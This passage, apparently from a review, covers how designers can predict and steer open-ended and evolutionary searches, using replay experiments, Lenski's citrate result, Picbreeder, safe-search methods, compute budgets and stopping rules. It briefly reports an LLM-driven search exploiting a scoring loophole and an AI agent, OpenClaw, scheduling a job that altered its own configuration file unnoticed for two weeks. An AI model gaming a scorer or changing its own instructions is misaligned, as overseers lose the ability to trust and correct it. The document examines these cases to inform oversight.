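*How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (Bundy, Ofria and Lenski, 2021) then varied the length of the history. Ten populations evolved in Avida, where Yedid had studied extinctions, and organisms were rewarded for performing 38 logic functions. The researchers took the most common organism from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 time steps. Each of these 30 organisms founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and the resulting 600 populations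 evolved for 100,000 steps. One environment kept the old rewards and added 38 new ones, while the other had only the new ones.

| Trait and environment | After a short history | After a long history |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness, old rewards kept | Selection several times as large as history | History as large as selection, or slightly larger |
| Fitness, old rewards removed | Selection largest, then chance, then history | Selection still larger than history |
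| Genome length, both environments | Chance and history about equal, selection negligible | History largest, selection small or negligible |

A designer who wants to redirect an old search may therefore have to remove the rewards that shaped it, because adding new ones leaves much of the effect of its past in place. This is partly because organisms that were already good at the old functions kept earning rewards for them, so the gaps between populations carried over. Selection barely affected genome length, which changed little in either environment when the rewards changed and mostly reflected where each population had come from.

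Strong selection can also make a trait recur when other settings change. *Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) varied how often mutation introduced each of Avida's 28 instructions. Three instructions, GET, PUT and NAND, stayed prominent under all four patterns of mutation because programs needed them for the calculations that earned rewards. A designer could count on those instructions appearing, and would have had trouble removing them by making mutation introduce them less often.

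### Citrate use in bacteria

The best-known result that did not recur comes from living bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski's laboratory started twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. Every day the researchers move 1 per cent of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose and about twelve times as much citrate. *E. coli* can live on the glucose but normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

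The populations have changed in similar ways. According to *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), a typical population became about 70 per cent fitter over 50,000 generations, while two typical populations differed in fitness by only a few per cent. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) adds that all twelve lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. But only one population evolved the ability to use citrate, after about 31,000 generations, and it then grew several times larger. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reported that it was still the only one after 30 years.

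The ability to use citrate might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or earlier mutations might have made it possible in this population. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from different points in the population's past and letting them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was enough, early and late bacteria should have produced citrate users equally often.

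The replays used 270 bacterial clones and produced 17 citrate-using mutants. The mutants came from 13 of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. Blount found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, which puts the ancestor's rate of producing them below about 4 in 10 trillion. Even the later clones produced them extremely rarely.

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, used DNA sequences to reconstruct what had happened. The population had split into three main lineages before citrate use evolved. In the lineage that eventually succeeded, 8 of the 37 clones tested had produced citrate users in the replays, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the other two. This pattern suggests at least two preparatory mutations, one before the lineages split and one in the successful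 lineage. The decisive mutation then copied a stretch of DNA, which put an inactive gene for taking in citrate under the control of a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. At first the new ability was too weak to be much use, but extra copies of the rearranged DNA made it strong enough for the population to expand.

Researchers still dispute what the case shows about chance. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, say that the lack of further citrate users in the experiment gives a misleading impression of how the trait evolves. Other citrate-using *E. coli* obtained in the laboratory had equivalent mutations. If citrate use is common under different growing conditions, then its rarity in the experiment comes from the conditions in Lenski's flasks rather than from the species. Similarly, rerunning an AI search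 measures how likely a result is under one group of settings, and the same result might be routine under another.

### Replaying a digital search from snapshots

Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, turn the method into a procedure for computer searches:

1. Choose a result and a past run that reached it. The method is most informative for rare results.
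2. Save snapshots of the population at different generations. If nobody saved them at the time, the experimenter can often repeat the run exactly, using its original seed, and save them then.
3. Restart many copies from each snapshot, with the same settings but new seeds. Each copy runs until the total number of generations matches the original. In a run of 1,000 generations, for example, a copy from generation 300 gets another 700.
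4. Count how many copies reach the result. The percentage estimates the chance of success from that point.
5. Look for snapshots between which this chance changes sharply. To save time, begin with widely spaced snapshots and add more where the chance changes.

Researchers ran the same search 1,000 times, looking for a small program that sorts numbers into three groups: below 1,000, from 1,000 to 2,000, and above 2,000. Each run evolved 500 programs for 200 generations and scored them by the share of 100 test cases they got right. Only 3 runs found a perfect program. More than half got stuck at exactly 75 per cent.

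Ferguson and Lalejini replayed each of the three successful runs 100 times from every generation up to the solution. In the first run, the best score rose from 48 to 75 per cent at generation 28, but the chance of success hardly moved. At generation 39 the chance jumped from 1 to 40 per cent while the best score stayed at 75. By generation 57 success was almost certain, although the solution did not appear for another 18 generations. With 100 replays per generation, an estimate of 40 per cent could be off by about 10 points, far too little to explain the jump.

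The other two runs went differently. In the second, the chance of success rose from 5 to 62 per cent as the best score went from 75 to 76. In the third, the chance did not rise when the score passed 75, and at times it fell substantially. It rose sharply only at the end, in the same event that led to the solution.

A designer who watches only the best score could therefore miss the moment when a result, wanted or feared, becomes likely. Inspecting the leading candidates may not help either. In the first run, the main line of descent did not change when the chance of the result jumped. The warning sign was even less obvious in an earlier Avida study that Ferguson and Lalejini describe, where a harmful mutation raised the chance of evolving a form of learning by 64 percentage points, 26 steps before the learning appeared.

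An experimenter can find out which change caused a jump by editing a snapshot. For example, if two mutations appeared together, the experimenter can give one group of copies only the first mutation and another group only the second. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest this for their second run but have not done it, so they know when the chances changed but not why.

### Planning around chance

To control a search, a designer needs to know how reliably it produces a trait, and rerunning it measures this. A designer can plan for a trait that recurs in nearly every rerun, as long as the settings stay the same. No setting will reliably produce a trait that depends on a rare early event, but a designer who has seen it once can save a snapshot of the search from the point where the trait became likely.

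Restarting from a snapshot can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If 0.3 per cent of runs from scratch succeed, as in Ferguson and Lalejini's experiment, a designer needs about 1,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The designer needs only six runs from the snapshot at generation 39 of the first run, where the chance of success was 40 per cent.

Frozen samples have already allowed a rare result to be recovered. Blount recounts that when the citrate users made their flask unusually cloudy in January 2003, the laboratory suspected contamination and threw the population away. Two months later, the laboratory restarted the population from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, which contained citrate users.

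Snapshots can also help a designer avoid a result. If the first run had found a dangerous solution, restarting from generation 38 instead of generation 39 would have cut the chance of finding it again from 40 to 1 per cent. But 1 per cent per run is still too high if the designer intends to run the search hundreds of times.

Choosing where to start is another way to reduce the role of chance. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) distinguishes convergent traits, which evolve reliably in a given niche, from contingent ones, which may make sense in hindsight but were never probable. It suggests using this distinction to decide which stage of life's history a digital search should start from. A designer could build in an improbable step and leave the probable ones to evolution. The starting organism can have lasting effects. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports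 that when self-copying programs arise only rarely in Avida, the first one to appear determines what can evolve later. When many kinds were available at the start, three of them or their close relatives took over most populations, so the outcome was fairly repeatable.

### What reruns cannot yet tell a designer

Replays take a lot of computation. Ferguson and Lalejini needed roughly 36,700 extra runs to study three successes, and they kept the task small to make this feasible. They also point out that replays cannot guide a search while it is running, because replaying a population takes longer than letting it finish. The result being studied must be defined precisely enough for a program to recognise it, and at least one run must already have produced it. This is a serious restriction in open-ended search, where the results that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of. It is also unknown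 whether an event that made success likely in one run would do so in another run, let alone in another system.

Nearly all the digital evidence comes from small worlds of simple programs. Organisms in Cosmos hardly interacted, and Taylor and Hallam warn that chance may play a different role where organisms interact more. The sorting task had a fixed score, so it was not an open-ended search.

When Ecoffet and colleagues proposed their forking experiment in 2020, they noted that earlier studies of chance had not covered recent open-ended algorithms. The replay studies that Ferguson and Lalejini list in 2026 cover microbes, worms and several kinds of digital evolution, but no search driven by a large language model. DiCode, which is such a search, was run in full eight times. Those runs gave a fairly precise average score in Craftax, but an average cannot show whether the language model invented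 similar training worlds each time. Runs with similar scores can still differ in important ways, as when one of Lenski's twelve populations began to live on citrate while all twelve were close in fitness.

To replay a language-model search, the designer would need a snapshot that includes the archive, any conversations that the agents carry forward, and the exact version of the model, not just a list of candidates. If the model's provider changed or withdrew that version, the designer could no longer restart the search under the same conditions, and the chances measured with the old version would not apply to its replacement.

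## Attempts to reach a chosen result or avoid a forbidden one

Rerunning a search shows how often a result appears when nobody tries to influence it. A more direct test of control is to choose a result in advance, then try to produce or prevent it. The best-known attempt to produce a chosen result used pictures that people had originally bred without a plan.

### Breeding the same pictures again

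Picbreeder is a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like. A small neural network draws each picture by computing a shade of grey for every pixel from its position and its distance from the centre. The site shows 15 pictures at a time, and the visitor picks the parents of the next 15. Researchers call this interactive evolution, because a person's choices take the place of a fitness function. Visitors can also publish a picture for others to develop further. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that over 1,000 users produced almost 10,000 pictures in seven years. Some users had a particular picture in mind, but the site as a whole had no goal. The pictures included a skull, a car and a butterfly.

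Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six Picbreeder pictures as targets. They used the same algorithm as Picbreeder, NEAT, and the same kind of network, so they knew the method could produce all six. But a program, rather than people, chose the parents, based on how closely each picture matched the target pixel by pixel. Each target had 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation.

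| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it, of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Only 26 of the 120 runs succeeded. Picbreeder's users had found the skull after 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 in total. The 20 runs that aimed for the skull went through about 90 million pictures and never came close.

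Woolley and Stanley checked whether a poor method of comparing pictures explained this. They gave the program the correct network structure for the simple pattern, leaving it only five connection strengths to adjust, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. The problem was instead that the pictures leading to a target don't look like it. The skull's ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users had kept them because they liked them. A program that scores pictures by their resemblance to a skull would discard the doughnut, and would do so sooner with a more accurate measure of resemblance.

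Even in the successful runs, the networks for the simple pattern had an average of 23.4 connections, whereas the original had 5. Woolley and Stanley think this happens because the program rewards any small repair that brings part of the picture closer to the target, and each repair adds structure. They expect such networks to be a worse basis for further evolution.

The experiment is good evidence against aiming directly at a distant target, but it doesn't show that another way of steering the search would have reached it. Woolley and Stanley didn't run novelty search on the six targets or ask a group of people to breed a skull. They say that breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person, and that users who come to the site with a specific picture in mind often get frustrated.

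The skull became a target only because it had already appeared. Suppose a million equally good pictures are possible and users find 10,000 of them at random. They are certain to find good pictures, but have only a 1 per cent chance of finding a particular one chosen beforehand. Woolley and Stanley suggest judging a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things rather than by whether it can repeat one of them. That standard is fair for a search meant to produce surprises, but a search could meet it even if the designer could not choose the result.

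Quality-diversity search is a more promising way to reach a target. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found a better solution for each cell of its grid than separate searches aimed at that cell. The best parent for one cell may come from a distant cell, which a search with a single target isn't designed to fill. A designer who wants one kind of result may therefore do better to search the whole grid than to search for that kind alone. But this works only for results that the designer can describe as a cell in the grid, and a higher average quality doesn't show how often a given cell will end up with a good enough solution.

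### Adding a person to novelty search

People can steer a search well when they can recognise a promising intermediate step. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, tested this in the two mazes from the original novelty search experiments. A screen showed the paths of a small group of robots, and the user selected the promising ones and pressed one of three buttons:

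- Step made slightly altered offspring of the selected robots.
- Novelty ran a short novelty search starting from them and returned a varied set of new robots.
- Optimize ran an ordinary search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

Six people who already knew about evolutionary algorithms each evolved five solutions per maze. The table gives the average number of robots each method had to try.

| Method | Medium map | Hard map |
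|---|---|---|
| Person with all three buttons | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Person without the Novelty button | 12,741 | 24,447 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Score for following the correct route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Score for closeness to the goal | 55,066 | Only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

Users could see the whole maze, which the robots could not. The program that rewarded robots for passing markers along the correct route had the same information but needed more than three times as many trials, so the information alone does not explain the users' advantage. Woolley and Stanley argue that a robot's progress along the route is an imperfect sign of what its offspring will do. A robot that makes a needless loop before turning the right way may not lead to better robots, and people notice this without having to write a rule for it.

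Novelty search made the human effort manageable. Users needed about 30 choices per solution in either maze with the Novelty button, compared with about 150 in the medium maze and almost 1,200 in the hard one without it.

This is the clearest case of people choosing a result and getting it, though it measures speed better than reliability. Users could start again when they thought a search was stuck, and the researchers counted the wasted trials as part of the same run. Users also tended to switch to Optimize near the end, so they used an objective to finish a search that novelty and human judgement had guided until then. And anyone can see which passages in a maze come before the goal, whereas nobody looking at a doughnut on Picbreeder could have known that it came before a skull.

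### A benchmark for avoiding unwanted niches

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark called selective discovery, which gives a program running MAP-Elites two lists of niches. The program has to find very good solutions for every niche on the first list without ever finding a high-scoring solution for any niche on the second. The designer steers the search by choosing which stored candidates may reproduce. For example, if the program evolves pictures and the designer wants boats but no weapons, it might favour parents from niches related to boats and avoid parents whose offspring often resemble weapons. The benchmark would also measure how much extra searching it takes to avoid the second list with a given level of confidence.

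It is unclear whether anyone has built a search that avoids a forbidden result. The difficulty is that MAP-Elites determines a candidate's niche and quality only after making and testing it. A program meant to avoid creating weapons would therefore identify a high-scoring weapon only after creating it.

Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested a simpler version for novelty search, in which the program must find as many new robot controllers as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall. A minimal criterion would not be enough, because the program can apply it only after testing a controller. The program must either build only controllers that cannot crash or predict which ones will crash before testing them.

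### Breeding from candidates that break the rules

In *Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius instead bred new candidates from forbidden ones. They evolved maps for strategy games, in which players start from bases and collect resources. A map is playable only if open paths connect each base to every other base and to every resource.

Their method keeps playable and unplayable maps in separate populations. Playable maps reproduce according to their novelty. Unplayable maps reproduce according to how close they are to being playable, using the score

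f = u₁ / (B(B − 1)) + u₂ / (R · B)

where B is the number of bases, R is the number of resources, u₁ counts blocked paths between bases, and u₂ counts blocked paths between bases and resources. Suppose a map has two connected bases and four resources, one of them walled in. Two of the eight paths between bases and resources are blocked, so the score is 0 + 2/8 = 0.25. A map with a score of 0 is playable. Maps don't mate across the two populations, but offspring move to whichever population they belong in.

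The largest maps were the hardest test, because only about 10 in a million random ones were playable. The researchers ran each method 50 times, for 100 generations of 100 maps each. In these runs, the program made new maps mainly by combining two parent maps.

| Method | Runs that found a playable map, of 50 | Playable maps at the end of successful runs, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain novelty search | 34 | 0.1 |
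| Novelty search with a minimal criterion | 7 | 85.9 |
| Two populations, unplayable maps selected for closeness to playable | 50 | 48.9 |
| Two populations, both selected for novelty | 30 | 44.1 |

The minimal criterion did badly because it gives the search no direction until the first playable map appears. Plain novelty search found playable maps more often but soon lost them, since nothing in its score favoured them. Selecting unplayable maps by how close they were to being playable succeeded every time. This advantage disappeared when the program made new maps only by mutating single parents, as all four methods then found a playable map in all 50 runs.

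Keeping unplayable maps works well for getting good maps, since a nearly playable map is often one mutation away from a playable one. Khalifa, Green and colleagues (2019) used a related method, which combines two populations with MAP-Elites, to make short Super Mario scenes that let players use particular game mechanics. Keeping candidates that break a rule would be a mistake if the rule were meant to exclude something dangerous. About half of the final maps were unplayable, and the program had bred from unplayable maps in every generation. The minimal criterion didn't prevent unplayable maps either. With mutation alone, only about 32 of its final 100 large maps were playable.

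The same experiments kept the number of bases on every map within set limits. Combining two maps could produce too many bases or too few, and the program repaired such maps at once by adding or removing bases at random. It could do this because counting bases and deleting one doesn't require analyzing the rest of the map. Liapis and colleagues had no equally simple repair for blocked paths. Whether the designer could exclude a fault therefore depended on how easily a program could correct it before the map entered the population.

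### Predicting danger before a trial

*Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* (Allmendinger and Knowles, 2011) studied searches in which testing a bad candidate destroys it and permanently reduces the population by one. This resembles an experiment with a fixed number of real robots. With 30 robots and one trial in 100 wrecking the robot, the experiment will run out of robots after about 3,000 trials, even if the program never breeds from a controller that caused a wreck.

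Some methods avoid such trials by assuming that similar candidates are about equally dangerous. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (2024) estimates the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the danger score s can change per unit of distance between candidates. If x₀ is a candidate already tested and h is the highest acceptable score, a new candidate x is safe when

s(x₀) + L · dist(x, x₀) ≤ h

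Suppose the limit is 10, a tested candidate scored 4, and L, the most the score can change per unit of distance, is 2. Every candidate within 3 units of the tested one is then safe, because its score can't exceed 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The program moves any candidate outside the safe region back into it before testing. In simulations, the method found the best solution with few or no unsafe trials.

That comes close to never trying a forbidden candidate, but the method had a fixed objective, and its guarantee depends on how accurately it estimates L. It would restrict novelty search more, because the most novel candidates tend to lie far from those already tested. A small change to a neural network can also change a robot's behaviour completely, which could make L much larger. If L were 60 instead of 2, the safe distance would shrink from 3 units to 0.1.

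A learned model can predict danger further away. Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, used one in an experiment close to the simpler benchmark of Ecoffet and colleagues. A simulated six-legged robot had to learn many ways of walking without leaving a circle with a radius of 2 metres. For each new behaviour, the program did the following:

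1. It searched for promising behaviours inside a model that predicted how the robot would move.
2. It discarded those that the model predicted would take the robot in an unsafe direction from its current position.
3. It tried the most novel of the rest on the robot and used the result to improve the model.
4. If the robot left the circle anyway, the program stopped exploring and used a known behaviour to bring it back.

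Over ten runs of 10,000 trials each, the robot took an average of 1 step outside the circle per run, compared with 908 with ordinary quality-diversity search and 1,039.5 with a version that had the model but no safety rule. The safety rule therefore caused the drop, and it didn't reduce the variety of behaviours found.

One step in 10,000 is a large improvement, but some steps still fell outside. The standard deviation of 2.8 suggests that most of them came from a few runs, so the average of 1 understates how often a bad run went outside. The program was also given the boundary of the danger zone from the start, and the boundary stayed the same however the robot learned to walk. An open-ended search might lack both advantages. The safety rule checked only where a behaviour was predicted to end, which is enough in an empty circle but could miss an obstacle on the way.

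*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) used MAP-Elites to plan movements inside a learned model. One task rewarded a jointed pendulum for raising its tip but forbade raising it above a certain height. With ordinary MAP-Elites, the pendulum spent 25.6 per cent of time steps in the forbidden zone. This fell to 1.1 per cent with a version that bred only from plans the model predicted to be safe. In a second pendulum task, the share fell from 3.01 to 0.63 per cent, but the uncertainty ranges overlap.

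A much simpler planner, which tried random sequences of actions in the model and picked the safest, was about as safe in both tasks. The protection therefore came mainly from predicting and avoiding danger, and MAP-Elites added little. Such planners still produce forbidden plans, but inside the model, where a crash damages nothing. They fail when the model is wrong. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying such errors by evolving agents in one simulator and testing them in a second, more accurate one that represents the real world.

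### Foxes, toads and bees

Animal breeders have been trying to get chosen results from evolved systems for much longer than AI researchers have. Ecoffet and colleagues cite two successes, the foxes that became tame in about 30 generations and the dogs that people bred from wolves. They contrast these with the cane toads in Australia and "killer bees", which resulted from an attempt to increase honey production.

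The fox breeders worked with a closed population. They decided which animals mated, saw how each fox reacted to people, and repeated the choice in every generation, so they could correct earlier mistakes. The people who released the toads made their choice once. After that, the toads found their own food and mates, and nobody could call them back. The cases differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. Ecoffet and colleagues offer them as illustrations rather than as a test.

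The foxes are also weaker evidence for the levers than they first appear, because the breeders applied an objective, tameness, to an animal that evolution had already produced. Their success suggests that the products of an open-ended process can respond well to an objective added afterwards. The maze users similarly explored with novelty first and optimized at the end. Aggressive foxes were also still born, and the breeders only excluded them from breeding. That was enough because one aggressive fox does little harm.

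A computer search gives its designer more power in some respects than a fox farm gives a breeder. The population is normally closed, the program can record every parent, and the designer can go back to an earlier snapshot. The comparison is weaker when candidates compete with one another or alter their surroundings, because selecting for one trait then changes the conditions for all the others. It fails for candidates that can act outside the computer, such as an agent with unrestricted internet access, which is more like a released toad.

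The trait also has to be observable. A breeder can judge a fox's tameness by approaching the cage, but a designer testing a learning agent sees only what it does in the test. The simulated mouse that had learned to run to the corner behaved just like one that had learned to find cheese, until somebody moved the cheese out of the corner.

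## Compute budgets, run length and the decision to stop

Every experiment described so far ended at a limit someone had set, such as 250,000 evaluations in the maze or 350,000 reproductions in Chromaria. A compute budget is easy to enforce because a program can count its evaluations and stop at the limit. But it doesn't control what the search finds before then.

### What a budget counts

A budget that caps one resource, such as processor time or the number of agents working at once, does not limit the others. In *TasteVal*, Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments, while a second, fixed model wrote and ran the code. Each run could use 40 hours of processor time on one H100, a powerful AI processor, and last 120 hours in total. The processor limit did not count the text that the tested model generated while thinking, so the model could keep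 planning until the 120 hours ran out. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it seemed to become 1.38 times as efficient with processor time, though the uncertainty range (0.86 to 2.18) means it may not have improved.

A cap on processor time doesn't fix the number of trials either. When one model both designed and ran the experiments, it fitted roughly three times as many training runs into the same 40 hours. A cap on spending constrains the number of trials even less. A small change that let the program reuse earlier text cut the cost of the tested model's calls about fivefold without affecting its performance. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert, so the money for one human attempt would pay for about 32 by the model. Designers worried about dangerous trials should therefore count the trials directly.

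### Drawing from a hundred niches

Suppose a search can produce 100 kinds of result, or niches, and each evaluation lands in one of them at random, with equal chances. After n evaluations, the average number of niches reached is

100 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

If each evaluation lands at random in one of 100 equally likely niches, a search fills about 63 niches after 100 evaluations and 90 after 230. Filling all 100 takes an average of 519 evaluations, because the last empty niche alone takes an average of 100.

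The budget determines roughly how many niches the search reaches, but not which ones, so a budget small enough to exclude a forbidden niche would exclude nearly all the others too. If each evaluation has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the forbidden niche, the chance of having hit it after n evaluations is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9 per cent after five evaluations and 63 per cent after 100. To keep the risk at 1 per cent, the designer could allow only one evaluation.

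A budget works better when the forbidden result is rare. If only one evaluation in 10,000 produces it, 100 evaluations have about a 1 per cent chance of producing it and still reach about 63 of the ordinary niches. But the designer has to know how rare the result is, and in a real search its probability changes as candidates build on earlier ones. In one of the runs that Ferguson and Lalejini replayed, the probability of the final result jumped within one generation.

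Designers also have to choose between one long run and several short ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search methods driven by language models on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each method on each task. On one scheduling task, with a tenth of the full budget, one method did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations and another with 36 runs of 22. Nobody yet knows how to predict the best split without trying many.

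The extra runs also exposed a flaw in the scoring of another task. Programs had to schedule 100 transactions as efficiently as possible, but the scoring program didn't check that the schedule included all of them. In two of one method's 40 runs, the search found a program that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99, which scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the chance of finding this loophole at least once is 40 per cent in ten runs and 87 per cent in 40. Running many copies helps expose such a fault during testing, but it also makes the fault more likely to appear in use.

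### Whether longer runs keep producing novelty

A search with 100 niches eventually runs out of new results, but an open-ended search is not supposed to, so its designer can't wait for it to finish.

Artificial-life researchers check for continuing novelty with activity statistics, which Mark Bedau and Norman Packard first used in 1992. They choose a kind of component, such as a gene, and add up the number of time steps each surviving component has existed. A gene present for 1,000 steps adds 1,000 to the total, and an extinct gene adds 0.

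Total activity can rise without anything new happening, because ten genes that never changed would add 10 to it at every step. Researchers therefore run a shadow population, which has a birth or death whenever the real one does but picks the component at random. They subtract the shadow's activity from the real population's to remove the part that chance can explain. If a gene existed for 1,000 steps in the real population and 900 in the shadow, its adaptive activity is 100. New activity counts only components that have just become significant by this measure.

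Total activity rose strongly in the fossil record but not in Bugs or Evita, two early artificial systems. A later system, Geb, did show open-ended trends. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied the method to ToLSim, a grid world in which creatures eat one another and pass on traits such as speed and lifespan. They ran it 20 times for 2 million steps. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in 8 runs and levelled off in 4, and the trend was unclear in the other 8. After they subtracted the shadow's activity, the total levelled off or fell in all 20 runs, and new activity stayed close to zero.

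Running ToLSim for longer produced no sign of new adaptations. However, de Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye, and they counted each value of a trait as a gene. They think the system might still pass if somebody tracked individuals or species instead of genes.

Most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), and Genesis did too. But a system that has plateaued may still start growing again later. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (2025) simulated changing technologies for up to 10,000 generations. Open-ended growth began early and in many runs under some settings, but late and in very few runs under others, where a designer who stopped early would probably have seen no sign of it.

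Lenski's *E. coli* populations show how hard it is to recognise a ceiling. Researchers fitted two curves to their fitness over the first 50,000 generations:

- With a ceiling: w = 1 + 0.7007 · t/(t + 4,431)
- Without a ceiling: w = (0.00515 · t + 1)^0.0950

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The first curve cannot exceed 1.7007. The second passes that value after about 52,000 generations and keeps rising at a slowing rate. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested both predictions with more than 1,100 competitions, using samples from nine of the populations.

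| Generations | Gain predicted with a ceiling | Gain predicted without a ceiling | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The bacteria improved more than either curve predicted, and the curve with a ceiling was much further off. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the data from the first 50,000 generations and again found that the curve without a ceiling fitted better, with both fitness measures they used. The margin was small: with the original measure, it explained 70 per cent of the variation, compared with 68 per cent for the curve with a ceiling. Higher fitness also doesn't imply novelty, since eleven of the twelve populations never gained the ability to live on citrate.

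Searches driven by language models tend to improve quickly and then slow down. In *Relay, Don't Route* (2026), Luo, Huang and colleagues analysed 60 runs of 100 generations, half with a cheap model and half with a stronger one. The first 20 generations produced 76 per cent of the total improvement with the cheap model and 79 per cent with the stronger one. Progress came in jumps, with a median of only seven breakthroughs per run. In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026), ten runs with identical settings ended with very different scores. Some kept improving, while others stopped improving early and never recovered within the budget.

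How long a run keeps improving also depends on the model. In TasteVal, 21 per cent of GPT-5's runs improved their chosen solution in the last 10 of the 40 hours, compared with 43 per cent for the newer Fable 5.1. All these language-model searches had a fixed score, so they show how long improvement lasts, but not how long an open-ended search would keep producing new kinds of result.

### Stopping at a plateau

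A fixed budget takes no account of what the search has found. It can end a run just before a useful result, or let it continue long after a dangerous one. Stopping when progress stalls seems more sensible, and Luo and colleagues give a precise version of this rule. Their program works in short blocks and calculates the relative gain ρ of each block, based on the quality and variety of a small set of saved programs. It acts when

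max(ρ over the last p blocks) < ε

With p = 3 and ε = 1 per cent, gains of 20, 6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 per cent would trigger the rule after the fifth block. Luo and colleagues then continue the search by handing the saved programs to a stronger model, because it may make progress where the cheap model has stalled.

The rule can easily stop a search that is only in a gap between jumps. Suppose each generation has a 3 per cent chance of a breakthrough. Twenty generations will then pass without one 54 per cent of the time, so such a gap is little evidence that the search has finished. The designer would have to wait about 100 generations to bring that figure below 5 per cent. Comparing runs early doesn't help much either. In the 30 runs with the cheap model, the ranking after 20 generations correlated at only 0.32 with the final ranking.

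Changes that make a jump possible may also build up during a plateau, as they did in Ferguson and Lalejini's replayed run. In the *E. coli* population that evolved citrate use, slower progress even helped the new ability survive. Leon and colleagues added the decisive mutation to bacteria from different points in the population's history. It raised fitness by about 1 per cent in the original ancestor and by a little over 2 per cent in the bacteria where it arose. At first, other mutations brought larger gains on glucose, so their carriers would have driven early citrate users extinct. The mutation was then often harmful for a period. It reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 later strains tested, by more than 20 per cent in five of them.

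Citrate use became likely only after further mutations had made the first step beneficial again and adaptation in the whole population had slowed. Weak citrate users could then survive long enough to improve. Stopping the experiment because gains were shrinking would have ended it as conditions were becoming favourable for the largest change. It would also be a mistake to leave a search running unwatched because its results had stopped changing.

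### Warning signs and regular reviews

A designer can also stop a search at a warning sign, such as the first candidate that tries to connect to the internet. This works only if somebody has thought of the sign in advance and it appears before the harm.

The sign may also be hard to find. Citrate users were still extremely rare at generation 31,500. If one cell in 10,000 had been a citrate user, a test of 100 random cells would have found none 99 per cent of the time. By generation 33,000, stronger citrate users had evolved and were driving the population's growth, as *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* describes.

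Reviewing the search at set intervals doesn't require choosing a sign to watch for in advance, but the search can change a lot between reviews. The *E. coli* laboratory freezes samples every 75 days, and citrate users went from extremely rare to dominant within three of those intervals. Software can change much faster. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that OpenClaw, a program that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer, scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later.

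Letting the model that runs the search decide when to stop also has problems. In the TasteVal transcripts, Fable 5.1 rarely stopped an experiment partway through unless the code had a bug. It tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas the human experts usually tested one change at a time. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer, it often listed, before any results came in, which ones would lead it to cancel the experiment. A designer could require such a list at the start of every run and have a separate program enforce it.

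### The same budget buys more over time

TasteVal measures a model's efficiency by comparing how much processor time the model and the best human expert use to reach the same score. If the expert uses 40 hours and the model uses 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 across the tasks, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37.

Among the leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate held for a year, the same budget would yield 16 times as much, and a designer would have to cut a 40-hour budget to 2.5 hours to keep it equally restrictive. But the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so the increase over a year could be between about 5-fold and 130-fold.

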